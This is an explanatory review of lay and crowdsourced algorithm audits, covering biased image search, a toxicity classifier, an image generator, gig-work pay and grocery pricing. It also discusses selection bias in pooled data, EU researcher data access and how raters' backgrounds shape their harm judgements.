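Personal experience strongly affected where participants looked and what they saw. Seventeen of the 23 drew on their own background, people they knew or the media. One participant, who mentioned being plus-size, noticed few large bodies in group pictures, and searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women were in the gaming community. Another search, for "person with disability", mostly returned canes and wheelchairs. In a later discussion, a participant with an autistic child in the family pointed out that such results could mislead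 relatives trying to understand a diagnosis, a problem that a researcher counting the wheelchairs could have missed.

Experience also led people to opposite conclusions from similar results. One participant who searched for "beautiful woman" thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Some thought results should match the world as it is, so a page of white male professors would be fair if most professors were white men. Seven participants went further and used the results to learn about the world. One of them saw many women in the pictures for an occupation and concluded that most people in it must be women. Someone who reasons this way cannot detect when the results misrepresent an occupation, because she is using those results as her standard.

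In the second part of the study, participants kept a diary for 14 days. They recorded anything they suspected, even if unsure, with a screenshot and a note on whom it might harm. They received $5 per entry, up to $30. Twenty-two people submitted 160 entries, 86 from deliberate searching and 74 from ordinary use. The entries from ordinary use average more than three per person in two weeks, but participants had just spent an hour discussing bias, which will have made them notice more of it than usual.

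These entries were suspicions, and nobody outside the study checked whether the algorithms were at fault. The researchers classed 77 of the 160 entries as describing a problem that was both algorithmic and harmful. They judged from what the participants had written, and other entries might have qualified with a fuller description.

In four workshops, groups of three to five participants then discussed a selection of the entries. The groups were good at identifying what they would need to know. One person asked whether the pictures of pierced ears in one complaint were search results or an advertisement from a company that sold earrings to women. Another group discussed a complaint that YouTube kept recommending game design videos featuring men, and wanted to know the user's search history, gender and age, and whether personalised advertising was switched on. Ten of the 23 participants had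 trouble at some point telling whether there was any bias, and one of them admitted that it was "just a feeling".

How a website displays results can make a pattern easier to see. Google Images shows dozens of pictures in a grid, and one participant recognised that nearly all the weddings on the page were Western only after spotting one that was not. A credit-card applicant, by contrast, sees only her own credit limit.

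### Lay auditors of a toxicity classifier

A tool can give a lay person some of that wider view. Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford built IndieLabel to let people without technical training audit Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as the *New York Times* use Perspective API to pick out comments for a moderator or reject them automatically. Normally, someone who wants to compare her standards with the program's would have to label thousands of comments herself.

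Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how IndieLabel shortens the work. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the full range of scores, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable. The tool then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how she would rate the rest of a large collection. The model uses collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films based on what people with similar tastes liked. Here it draws on the individual ratings that people gave when they labelled the system's training data.

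Next, the auditor picks a topic, or defines one by typing a few words, and sees a chart of where Perspective API agrees and disagrees with her predicted ratings. She reads the comments behind the disagreements, chooses some as evidence and explains what is wrong with them. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) compared the findings of 17 non-technical participants with those of published expert audits. Each finding was a topic on which Perspective API's output differed from the participant's own view, supported by example comments. The participants rediscovered problems that experts had reported and raised others that had received little attention. They found that Perspective API missed hatred expressed without obvious insults, and that it penalised slurs reclaimed by the communities they targeted, as well as ordinary discussion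 of race or sexual assault.

The experiment gives good evidence that lay people can produce useful findings about a whole system when someone has built them the right tool. It gives weaker evidence that they see things experts cannot, because the experts in the earlier audits worked without IndieLabel, and an expert who spent half an hour with it might have found the reclaimed slurs too. The predicted ratings could also mislead. If few people in the training data have views like the auditor's, the model may predict other people's opinions instead, and 20 ratings can do little to correct it. Auditors can guard against this by reading the actual comments, but only for the comments they open.

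Later expert work supports two of the lay findings. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API. They found that the services let through too much implicit hate speech, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people, and penalised reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. Most user audits never receive this kind of independent check, though it does not verify each complaint from the 17 participants. It also shows a workable division of labour, in which a few lay people identify the types of comment that matter and an automated audit can then test them in bulk.

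The participants disagreed about what the program should do with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a writer used it to insult someone, and others did not want to see the word at all. A developer who received both complaints would have two accurate accounts of the same behaviour and would still have to decide what to do. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version of the tool, released with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

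### Checking what users report about an image generator

Perspective API returns a number, but an image generator can return a different picture each time it gets the same written description, so one offensive result may be a fluke. Deng and colleagues (2025) developed WeAudit, a workflow and online system that helps users audit image generators alone and together. Over three weeks, 45 students used it to look for harmful behaviour in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They submitted 164 reports and tagged the kind of harm they thought they had found.

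This study checked its results more thoroughly than the diary study did. The researchers asked 84 Prolific workers to verify the students' reports, and the average agreement rate was 80.35%. They also showed reports to ten generative AI practitioners to learn whether a company could act on them.

The agreement suggests that the students were not simply imagining problems. It does not show how many of the reports were correct, because the verifiers were also lay people and may have shared the students' assumptions. The verifiers may also have rejected correct reports, because they could not see some of the harms. A picture that misuses a religious garment, for example, may look normal to someone from another tradition. If organisers discard every report that most verifiers reject, they risk losing the discoveries for which they wanted a varied crowd.

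The students' tags clustered on race and gender, perhaps because these are the generator's most common faults or because students have heard most about them. The researchers would have needed an independent list of Stable Diffusion's faults to tell which. People in the diary study did get ideas for searches from films, the news and earlier discussions of bias. A crowd that learns what to look for from public debate will probably be worst at finding harms that nobody has yet debated, unless some of its members have experienced those harms themselves.

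| Study | Lay auditors | System | What counted as a finding | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVos and colleagues | 23 | Google Images, then any online system | Anything a participant suspected of causing harm | Fellow participants, for a small selection |
| Lam and colleagues | 17 | Perspective API | A topic where the program departed from the auditor's view | The researchers, against earlier expert audits |
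| Deng and colleagues | 45 | Stable Diffusion | A written report of a harm | 84 crowdworkers |

### Bounties and open invitations

Companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security holes in their software. A bias bounty applies the same idea to harmful behaviour. In 2021 Twitter announced what Li and colleagues call the industry's first bias bounty, held at the AI Village of the hacker conference DEF CON. Twitter published the code of its cropping algorithm and invited entrants to assess it for bias, hoping to find a broader range of problems than users had found. When its researchers shared the results that September, they acknowledged that a professional audit cannot foresee every issue and stressed the value of hearing directly from the communities that use a product.

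In the September 2020 audit, Twitter users had to post a picture and look at the preview, while a bounty entrant with the code could run thousands of pictures and calculate a rate. This method can reveal statistical patterns that no single user would notice, but mostly to people who can program. Such a contest therefore does more to add experts than to bring in lay people. Twitter's concession about professional audits is more persuasive because the company had run one itself, but it does not show that it was lay entrants who found what the professionals had missed.

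Other open invitations require less skill. Several projects have opened red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to the public in some form. Attenberg and Ipeirotis designed "Beat the Machine", a game-like task in which crowdworkers look for cases that a predictive model gets wrong. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) places such efforts on a spectrum from practitioner-directed to user-directed. The spectrum includes Dynabench, a research platform where people try to provoke errors in AI models, and Google's AI Test Kitchen, which let users try experimental chatbots and report problems.

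The number of successful attacks in such an event is hard to interpret. A high total may mean that the system is weak, that the attackers are skilled or that the organisers count trivial failures. People trying to break a chatbot also behave differently from people asking it about a rent dispute, so they may find dangerous answers that ordinary users would never encounter and miss bland, plausible mistakes that thousands of users receive every day.

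*MonitrLLM* (2026) starts from the second kind of failure. It is an infrastructure that communities can use to evaluate language models, and it records how people naturally use a model, what they were trying to do, and whether they thought it had worked. A tester's knowledge of her own purpose is valuable evidence because an answer can be polite and accurate but still useless for the task. Organisers can also pool many people's records and compare the results for different groups.

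### What each group misses

Experts mostly miss problems they do not think to test for. According to Li and colleagues, auditors designed most of their methods to detect statistical disparities, and these methods may miss an image that demeans a community or a platform that silences it. Microsoft's developers did not foresee how people would treat Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours users had it posting racist and misogynistic messages, as Shen and colleagues recount.

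Lay users mostly miss patterns that show up only across many people. They also struggle to establish causes. They can see that an image preview cropped out a face, but the reason could be lighting, contrast, position or skin colour, and separating these takes many controlled comparisons.

The strongest audits have often combined lay and expert knowledge, sometimes in one person. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher, found that facial-analysis software she needed for a project did not detect her face unless she put on a white mask. That experience gave her a hypothesis, which she and Timnit Gebru tested on three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women more often than white people. A researcher with the same training whose face the software had detected would have had less reason to run the test, and someone with Buolamwini's experience but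 without her training or resources might only have posted a complaint.

None of these studies asked lay people and domain experts to search the same system independently, with the same time and tools. The IndieLabel experiment came closest, comparing lay findings with older expert audits. A fair comparison for a medical chatbot would give patients and doctors the same access, then have a separate panel assess everything they reported. Doctors would probably catch more of the unsafe doses, and patients would probably notice advice they could not afford or follow at home, but the audits of image searches and comment filters cannot confirm these guesses. Doctors have clinical knowledge that helps them judge whether an answer is right, while no profession has equivalent expertise in whether a preview crops a photograph fairly.

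The three designed studies also had lay people judge short outputs, such as a comment, a generated picture or a page of search results. They did not test whether lay people can review the long action records of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own. A reviewer might have to read hundreds of steps to find one that exceeded the agent's permission, or notice that several harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful. Personal experience would still help the reviewer recognise a bad outcome, but it would help much less in finding the step that caused it.

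## What can be learned by pooling many users' data?

The business owners who accused Yelp of punishing firms that didn't advertise could each see only what happened to their own reviews. Organisers can overcome this limit by asking many people for records of what a system did to them, such as payslips, prices or recommended videos, and comparing the records. Researchers call this data donation. It closely resembles the crowdsourced design that Sandvig and colleagues described, although the records often come from people's ordinary use of a system rather than from a scripted test.

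The organisers recruit contributors, collect their records, clean and link them, compare groups or periods, and publish the result, and each of these steps can distort the finding.

### How much of the fare does Uber keep?

The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, or WAO, is a group at Princeton and Penn State that has helped workers investigate app-based employers since 2022. Its main tool, FairFare, estimates Uber's "take rate", the percentage of the passenger's payment that the company keeps. Drivers know what Uber paid them for a ride but usually not what the passenger paid.

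Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe in *FairFare* how they built the tool with a drivers' union in Colorado. They first proposed that drivers display a code in the car that passengers could scan to enter the price of the ride. The drivers rejected this because passengers might complain or Uber might treat the sign as forbidden advertising, and either could lead to a driver losing her account. The team switched to Argyle, a company that retrieves workers' pay records from platforms with the workers' consent. To check Argyle's figures, one researcher drove for Uber while another rode as the passenger, and the figures matched what both saw in the app.

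The union recruited drivers through its email list, WhatsApp groups and visits to the local airport. Forty-five linked their accounts, which gave the team usable data on 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. The average take rate was 30%. Drivers surveyed before seeing their results had guessed 55%, while the actual figure in that comparison was 33%.

The result is fairly credible because it is well below the drivers' own guess, even though a sample recruited by a union might be expected to make Uber look bad. However, the team removed rides with a negative take rate, which can occur when a discount leaves Uber with a loss, and this raises the average. The average also doesn't show how much the take rate changed over time, from a peak of about 44% around 2021–2022 to about 24% in 2024.

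NELP, an American workers' rights group, cited a study that put Uber's take rate at 42% (NELP, 2025). The two figures may cover different drivers, years and fees, so they do not necessarily conflict. Anyone who publishes a take rate has to state which drivers, years and fees it covers.

FairFare has since grown well beyond Colorado. By December 2025, it held data on four million rides from over a thousand accounts (Schwarz, 2025, *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*).

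### Pay before and after a new algorithm

Dana Calacci, now a member of WAO, had already worked on a simpler audit of the delivery company Shipt. Until 2020, Shipt paid workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. It then switched to an undisclosed formula. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a text-message service that collected screenshots of workers' pay histories. Software read the numbers from the screenshots, and workers could ask the service how the change had affected their own pay.

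By October 2020, 201 workers had sent in 5,684 orders. The software sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 order into a $6 one, so the researchers discarded records whose figures did not add up. They also excluded very large orders and workers who had sent in fewer than ten orders. This left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what each order under the new formula would have paid under the old one. The new formula paid the average worker 57 cents more per order, yet 41% of the workers had taken a pay cut. A worker comparing her own payslips could have found her pay cut, but not that other workers were gaining. One weakness of the method is that the researchers classed any order that did not fit the old formula as paid under the new one, so a misread number that was not caught by the checks could look like a change in pay.

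Few companies publish a formula that outsiders can use to check pay. But people in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used this right to study Uber in the UK. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests such data on drivers' behalf. The data covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips.

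Even when the law requires a company to hand over records, the company controls their format. Each driver's data arrived as 40 to 45 files. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. For a year from February 2022, the field that had recorded the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate take rates for that period.

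Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of the fare, but in 2023 it began to vary the passenger's price and the driver's pay independently. Its average cut stayed at 25%, as the company said, but drivers who complained that it took half the fare on some trips were also right. The median cut rose to 29%, because Uber kept a larger share of the fare on most trips and lost money on some others. It also tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares. After paying drivers, Uber earned 38% more per driver for each hour on a trip.

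### Shoppers and viewers

Volunteers can also create the records together. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test of the grocery service Instacart, run with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers put the same items from the same store into their baskets at the same time, mostly while on a video call with the researchers, and sent in screenshots of the prices. Many of the screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store, and the researchers could use only 193 people's submissions.

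Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74% of the items. For these items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34 for some people and $123.93 for others.

Prices did not differ meaningfully by age, race, gender or income. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned prices at random, although a test with 193 people could have missed a small difference between groups. The claim that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year is weaker, because it applies the roughly 7% spread in basket prices to a whole year's shopping, but a family given random prices would sometimes get the low ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended its item price tests that December.

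Pooled records are easy to misread, as an older project shows. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) drew on 37,380 volunteers who installed a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching. Its best-known finding was that 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. But Mozilla also cites YouTube's statement that recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time, so recommended videos could make up about that share of reports even if they were no worse than others. Mozilla also compared reporting rates, which is a better measure, and found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

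Only 1,662 of the volunteers, about 4%, filed a report. Mozilla warned of selection bias in a passage quoted in htxt's *Mozilla’s crowdsourced report about YouTube raises concerns* (2021). The reports came from people who chose both to install the extension and to use it.

### When contributors select themselves

All these audits relied on volunteers, and people who believe a system has mistreated them have more reason to volunteer. Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers and an app underpays 100 of them, or 10%. If 30% of the underpaid drivers send in data, compared with 10% of the others, the organisers receive records from 30 underpaid drivers and 90 others. Underpaid drivers then make up 25% of the sample.

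A larger sample does not fix this. With 100,000 drivers who behave in the same way, the organisers would hear from 3,000 underpaid drivers and 9,000 others, which is still 25%. They would be more confident in the wrong answer, because the usual margin of error would shrink from about eight percentage points to less than one.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction if underpaid drivers are more afraid of losing their accounts. The true figure in every row of this table is 10%.

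| Underpaid drivers' likelihood of contributing, compared with other drivers | Share underpaid in the pooled sample |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 18% |
| Three times as likely | 25% |
| Five times as likely | 36% |

Organisers who see that 25% of contributing drivers were underpaid can't calculate the share among all drivers unless they know how likely underpaid drivers and other drivers were to contribute. They would also see 25% if the app underpaid 40% of all drivers and those drivers were half as likely as others to send in data.

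Some conclusions do not require a representative sample. The Instacart volunteers did not resemble the American population, but their screenshots still prove that the service charged different prices for the same item. The screenshots do not establish what share of all customers saw the highest price, because the volunteers may have differed from other customers in ways that affected their prices.

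### What organisers can do about it

Organisers can invite people at random instead of appealing for volunteers. This requires a list of everyone the system affects, which usually only the company has. The sample can still be biased if some people decline, but paying contributors gives people without a grievance a reason to accept. The Markup, an American news organisation, partly followed this approach with Citizen Browser, which paid a panel of people to share what Facebook showed them.

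Weighting takes less work. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 invented drivers work full time, and that the app underpays 30% of them but only 5% of the 800 part-timers. If full-timers are more likely to contribute simply because they have more at stake, they will be over-represented and the pooled figure will be too high. The organisers can correct this by calculating the rate in each group and giving the full-timers' rate a fifth of the weight, to match their share of all drivers, which returns the true 10%.

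Weighting works only if pay does not affect who contributes within each group. If underpaid drivers are three times as likely as other drivers to contribute, whether they work full time or not, weighting lowers the estimate only from 25% to 22%. Organisers rarely know how much of the bias comes from something they recorded.

A sample can look representative and still mislead. Binns and colleagues found that 58% of their drivers were under 40, close to the 52% in an earlier study that used Uber's own records. This is reassuring about age, but drivers who signed up with a workers' rights organisation may still have had worse experiences than others of the same age, as the researchers acknowledge.

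Matched comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. The Instacart test held the store, items and time constant. Binns and colleagues followed the 114 drivers for whom they had monthly data from the year before and the year after the change to Uber's pricing. Average hourly pay for these drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them were worse off. New drivers earned more than established ones, so an average over all drivers would have reflected changes in who was driving as well as the change in pay.

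Matching does not make the contributors typical. Calacci and Pentland could tell with some confidence which of their 140 workers had lost money, but the 41% figure applies only to those workers, not to everyone who delivered for Shipt. A comparison over time also does not prove what caused a change. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed while Uber was altering its prices.

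### Privacy and company rules

Pay records show where and when people worked, and sometimes nearly all of their income. A platform that obtained them could recognise a driver from a few trips, even without a name. The FairFare team stores names and account details separately from trip data, and drivers can have their records deleted. Worker Info Exchange kept the raw files on an office laptop that only a senior staff member could use, and removed names before passing data to the researchers. The Shipt service told workers the average pay in their area only if at least ten others had registered there.

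These precautions can't remove the risk entirely. Calacci and colleagues warn that a court order could still reveal who had contributed to FairFare, and that drivers must trust Argyle as well as the researchers. The union's organisers found that some drivers remained wary despite repeated invitations. Their reluctance is also a problem for accuracy, because the drivers who depend most on their accounts may be the least willing to join.

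Companies can limit what an audit collects. Uber forbids drivers from asking passengers what they paid, and the Colorado organisers said that drivers had lost their accounts over such conversations. Drivers can avoid asking by linking their accounts to an audit tool, but this works only while the platform makes the price available. FairFare left out Lyft because Lyft's data did not include passengers' prices when the team built the tool. A legal request for data does not need the company's permission, though Calacci and colleagues note that platforms did not fully comply with some of Worker Info Exchange's requests.

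### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act could let researchers study a platform without recruiting its users, though its data-access rules cover only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. For non-public data, such as records of what a platform showed its users, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which examines the request and sends it to the platform. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, to consider first whether public data would be enough.

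The European Commission (2025) explains that applicants for non-public data must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge, and study either the "systemic risks" that the law describes or what platforms do to reduce them. A drivers' union therefore could not apply in its own name. Platforms must document the data and provide it through a programming interface or a secure environment, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by the Croatian regulator HAKOM. That would spare researchers some of the guesswork that Uber's files required. Data on all users would also eliminate self-selection, although researchers would have to trust that the company's records were complete. They could use data pooled from users to check those records.

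So far the process has been slow. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team recounts applying on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and getting an answer on 19 February 2026. Its request had failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure.

Citing a Commission official, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 but had not yet received any data. The Commission and national regulators had met the platforms the day before to help launch the first requests. Even if these succeed, they won't give researchers access to the records behind the pay and price audits, because the list of covered services in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* includes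 TikTok and Google Search but not Uber or Instacart.

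## Do people of different backgrounds judge the same behaviour differently?

Payslips and screenshots can establish what an algorithm did, but someone still has to judge whether it was harmful or unfair. People disagree about this even when they see much the same output. Participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues, for example, disagreed about pages of search results.

Researchers test whether judgements vary with background by showing many people the same cases and recording each person's background. A difference between groups does not show which group is right.

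### Biased search results

The study closest to a user audit is *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,179 people in the US rated the harmfulness of bias in image search results on a seven-point scale. Each participant saw three pages of results that earlier researchers had criticised for bias, and a fourth page that showed trees or flowers. Of the first three, one concerned gender (such as "doctor", which returned only white men), one sexual orientation (such as "weddings", with only heterosexual couples) and one race (such as "babies", with only white babies).

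The table gives the share of each group who rated a page at least "somewhat harmful". "Marginalised" is the researchers' own term.

| Page criticised for bias over | Marginalised genders / others | Marginalised sexual orientations / others | Marginalised races / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 69.1% / 45.2% | 67.1% / 56.5% | 54.9% / 61.6% |
| Sexual orientation | 41.6% / 23.5% | 47.2% / 27.7% | 27.6% / 35.2% |
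| Race | 74.5% / 56.0% | 75.9% / 61.6% | 62.9% / 66.2% |

These groups also differ in other ways, such as how much discrimination they face, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate the factors. For people of marginalised genders, the odds of giving a harsher rating were 1.56 to 1.89 times those of other people, depending on the page. For people of marginalised sexual orientations, the odds were 1.25 to 1.84 times as high.

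Both ratios were highest on the page about the group's own treatment, but were above 1 on all three pages. For example, people of marginalised genders also judged the racial bias more harshly, so they were not only recognising bias against themselves.

Race did not follow this pattern. People of marginalised races rated the gender and race pages no more harshly than other people did, and rated the sexual orientation page significantly more mildly. Kingsley and colleagues suggest that publicity about discrimination may have made people of every race alert to it, but they call this speculative.

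People who experienced discrimination more often in daily life gave harsher ratings on all three pages. So did people with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations, with odds ratios of about 1.3 to 1.4. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

The researchers also conclude that awareness of bias in society makes people rate harm more severely. Their figures support this only in part. People who called themselves "not at all aware" did give the mildest ratings, but those who were "not very aware" gave harsher ratings than the "very aware" on every page, after adjusting for the other factors in the model.

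The models covered only the three biased pages, so they cannot show whether the people who gave harsher ratings were better at recognising harm or would have rated almost anything as more harmful.

Participants' written explanations suggest that they disagreed partly about values and partly about what was on the page. The researchers read 108 explanations from people who had rated a page as not harmful. In 47, the participant treated the search as a technical matter and was satisfied if the pictures matched the search terms. In another 31, the participant thought the page was diverse enough, often after considering race but overlooking gender or sexual orientation. A checklist might help people notice what they had overlooked, but it would not persuade someone who thinks a search engine has no duty to show a varied set of doctors.

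### Fairness in bail decisions

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) found that politics and personal experience were the main predictors of people's fairness judgements. The study surveyed 329 people in the US about an algorithm modelled on COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it was fair for the algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant, including the current charge, earlier offences, juvenile record, age, gender and race.

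Conservatives thought it fairer than liberals did to use most of these facts. The average rating rose by 0.24 with each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", a difference of almost one point between the two ends. Age, gender, race and education had no significant effect on the average.

About 15% of participants, or 48 people, had attended a bail hearing. They rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other participants did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Their ratings of the other six facts did not differ significantly. Serving on a jury or working in law made no significant difference to any rating.

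The result for bail hearings is plausible, but it comes from few people and many comparisons. The researchers tested ten characteristics against eight facts, so about four of the 80 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Both juvenile results passed a stricter 1% threshold. Even so, they do not show that attending a hearing changed anybody's mind, because some attendees may have been defendants or their relatives, who could have held these views already.

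Liberals and conservatives rated the eight facts differently, but their ratings put the facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge among the fairest to use and race among the least fair. An organiser who asked them to pick the most unfair practices would therefore find broad agreement, while one who asked whether each practice was acceptable would see a political divide.

### Cases, individuals and groups

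Ratings vary because some cases are worse than others, some people are stricter than others, and groups differ on average. Statisticians measure this variation as variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their overall mean, and divide it among these sources.

Suppose four people rate three cases for harm from 0 to 10. Two of them belong to group A and two to group B.

| Rater | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Rater's average |
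|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| A2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The overall mean is 5 and the total variance is 7.67. It divides as follows:

- **Cases:** their averages are 3, 5 and 7, so they lie 2, 0 and 2 points from the mean. The average of the squares is 2.67, or 35% of the total.
- **Groups:** A averages 6 and B averages 4, so each lies 1 point from the mean. This contributes 1, or 13%.
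- **Individuals:** each rater's average lies 2 points from the average of the rater's own group. This contributes 4, or 52%.

Knowing someone's group tells an organiser little about that person here, since B1 is stricter than A2 although group A is stricter on average.

Real ratings never divide this neatly. Some variance remains because people are inconsistent or react to a particular case in their own way. Groups can also react differently to particular cases. People who had attended a bail hearing differed from others over juvenile records in particular, and averaging their ratings of all eight facts would have hidden this difference.

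Many studies report a related measure called partial eta squared, which is the variation that one factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports it for people's judgements of different types of decision-making algorithm. The type of algorithm had a value of 0.24 for fairness, 0.17 for trust, 0.18 for objectivity and 0.20 for support, while political leaning had values of only 0.01 to 0.02. The type of algorithm therefore affected people's judgements far more than their politics did.

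### How 2% of the variance can change a verdict

A factor that explains 2% of the variance in judgements barely helps predict what one person will say. But oversight often ends in a yes-or-no verdict, and when a case is close to the threshold, a small difference between groups can decide the outcome.

Suppose many people rate one case for harm, and their ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two groups each contain half of the raters, and group membership explains 2% of the variance.

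The variance between the groups is then 0.02, so each group's mean lies √0.02, or 0.141, from the overall mean. The remaining variance of 0.98 is within the groups, so each has a standard deviation of √0.98, or 0.990. If a rating above the overall median of 0 counts as a flag, the stricter group's mean is 0.141 / 0.990 = 0.143 standard deviations above the median. In a normal distribution, 55.7% of that group's members then flag the case. The more lenient group's mean is equally far below the median, so 44.3% of its members do.

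Under a simple majority vote, a large crowd from the stricter group will flag this case and a large crowd from the more lenient group will pass it. But someone who guessed each person's vote from that person's group would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Share of variance that group membership explains | Stricter group flags | More lenient group flags |
|---|---|---|
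| 1% | 54% | 46% |
| 2% | 56% | 44% |
| 5% | 59% | 41% |
| 10% | 63% | 37% |
| 20% | 69% | 31% |

The gap in percentage points is widest when the threshold for a flag is the median rating. If only the top 10% of ratings count as flags and group membership explains 2% of the variance, 12.5% of the stricter group and 7.5% of the other group flag the case. The gap narrows to five points, but the stricter group is about two-thirds more likely to flag the case. The group difference will not change a majority verdict on a case that nearly everyone condemns or nearly everyone accepts.

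The flag rates in this example, 55.7% and 44.3%, give an odds ratio of 1.58, close to the smallest odds ratio for gender that Kingsley and colleagues found in the search-results study. An odds ratio of that size can sound dramatic and 2% of variance negligible, but both can describe the same difference.

### Labels for tweets and faces

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) recruited 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk to identify misogynistic hate speech in tweets. Three of the researchers, including an expert in anti-discrimination law, had already classed 50 of the 140 tweets as hateful, so the workers' answers could be compared with theirs. Each worker gave a yes-or-no answer for 15 tweets, then chose either a type of hate speech or "not hate speech" for 15 others.

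In the yes-or-no round, women flagged 42% of the tweets and men 31%. Yet women agreed with the experts 63% of the time and men 65%, which is not a significant difference. By the experts' standard, women's additional flags must have been wrong about as often as right. In the other round, women and men did not differ significantly in how much they flagged.

Politics had a clearer effect. In both rounds, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts more often than centrist or right-leaning workers did. Right-leaning workers flagged more tweets as misogynistic than left-leaning workers did, 42% against 29% in the yes-or-no round. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the patronising view that women need men's protection, also flagged more tweets and agreed less with the experts.

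However, the agreement scores are a weak measure of skill. The experts had passed 90 of the 140 tweets, so a worker who never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 64% of the time, which was also the average score in the yes-or-no round. The experts' labels are also open to dispute, as Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge, and left-leaning workers may simply have shared the experts' idea of hate speech.

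The researchers also interviewed nine other workers. Some said they followed a client's definition of hate speech even when they disagreed with it, because the client might otherwise refuse to pay. Paid workers' ratings may therefore differ less than their private opinions do.

In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (2024), Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues recruited 98 labellers, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, to look at portraits and estimate each person's income, competence, warmth and social status. Labellers also rated how much they saw the person as competition. The effect size (partial eta squared) of the labeller's ethnicity was 0.14 for income and 0.24 for competence.

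These values are much larger than those for political leaning in the 2025 study, but they measure something narrower. They compare the differences between ethnic groups with the differences between labellers' averages, and leave out the variation from one portrait to the next. The sample also inflates them, because with seven groups and 98 people, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.07 on average. A standard correction reduces the estimate for income to about 0.08 and for competence to about 0.18.

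The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had an even larger effect on estimated income, with a value of 0.27. Labellers of different ethnicities did not differ significantly in how the portraits' ethnicity affected their ratings of income, competence, warmth and status. They differed mainly in how high their ratings were overall, which could partly reflect how they used a scale that ran from "low" to "high" without any amounts. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that labels for faces will contain bias whoever does the labelling. With only eight portraits per ethnic group, some of the difference may come from the particular people photographed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a varied crowd will disagree about a stereotype.

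In another study, 210 workers drew boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street photographs. Their accuracy also varied with ethnicity, although stereotypes about people should hardly matter in this task. Haliburton and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they advise readers not to conclude that some ethnic groups are better labellers. Differences in income or working conditions between the recruited groups could have produced the result.

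### Safety ratings of chatbots

Google researchers built a dataset called DICES to study how people of different backgrounds judge the safety of chatbot conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). For one part of it, 104 Americans of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and political content, and a "yes" to any question counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

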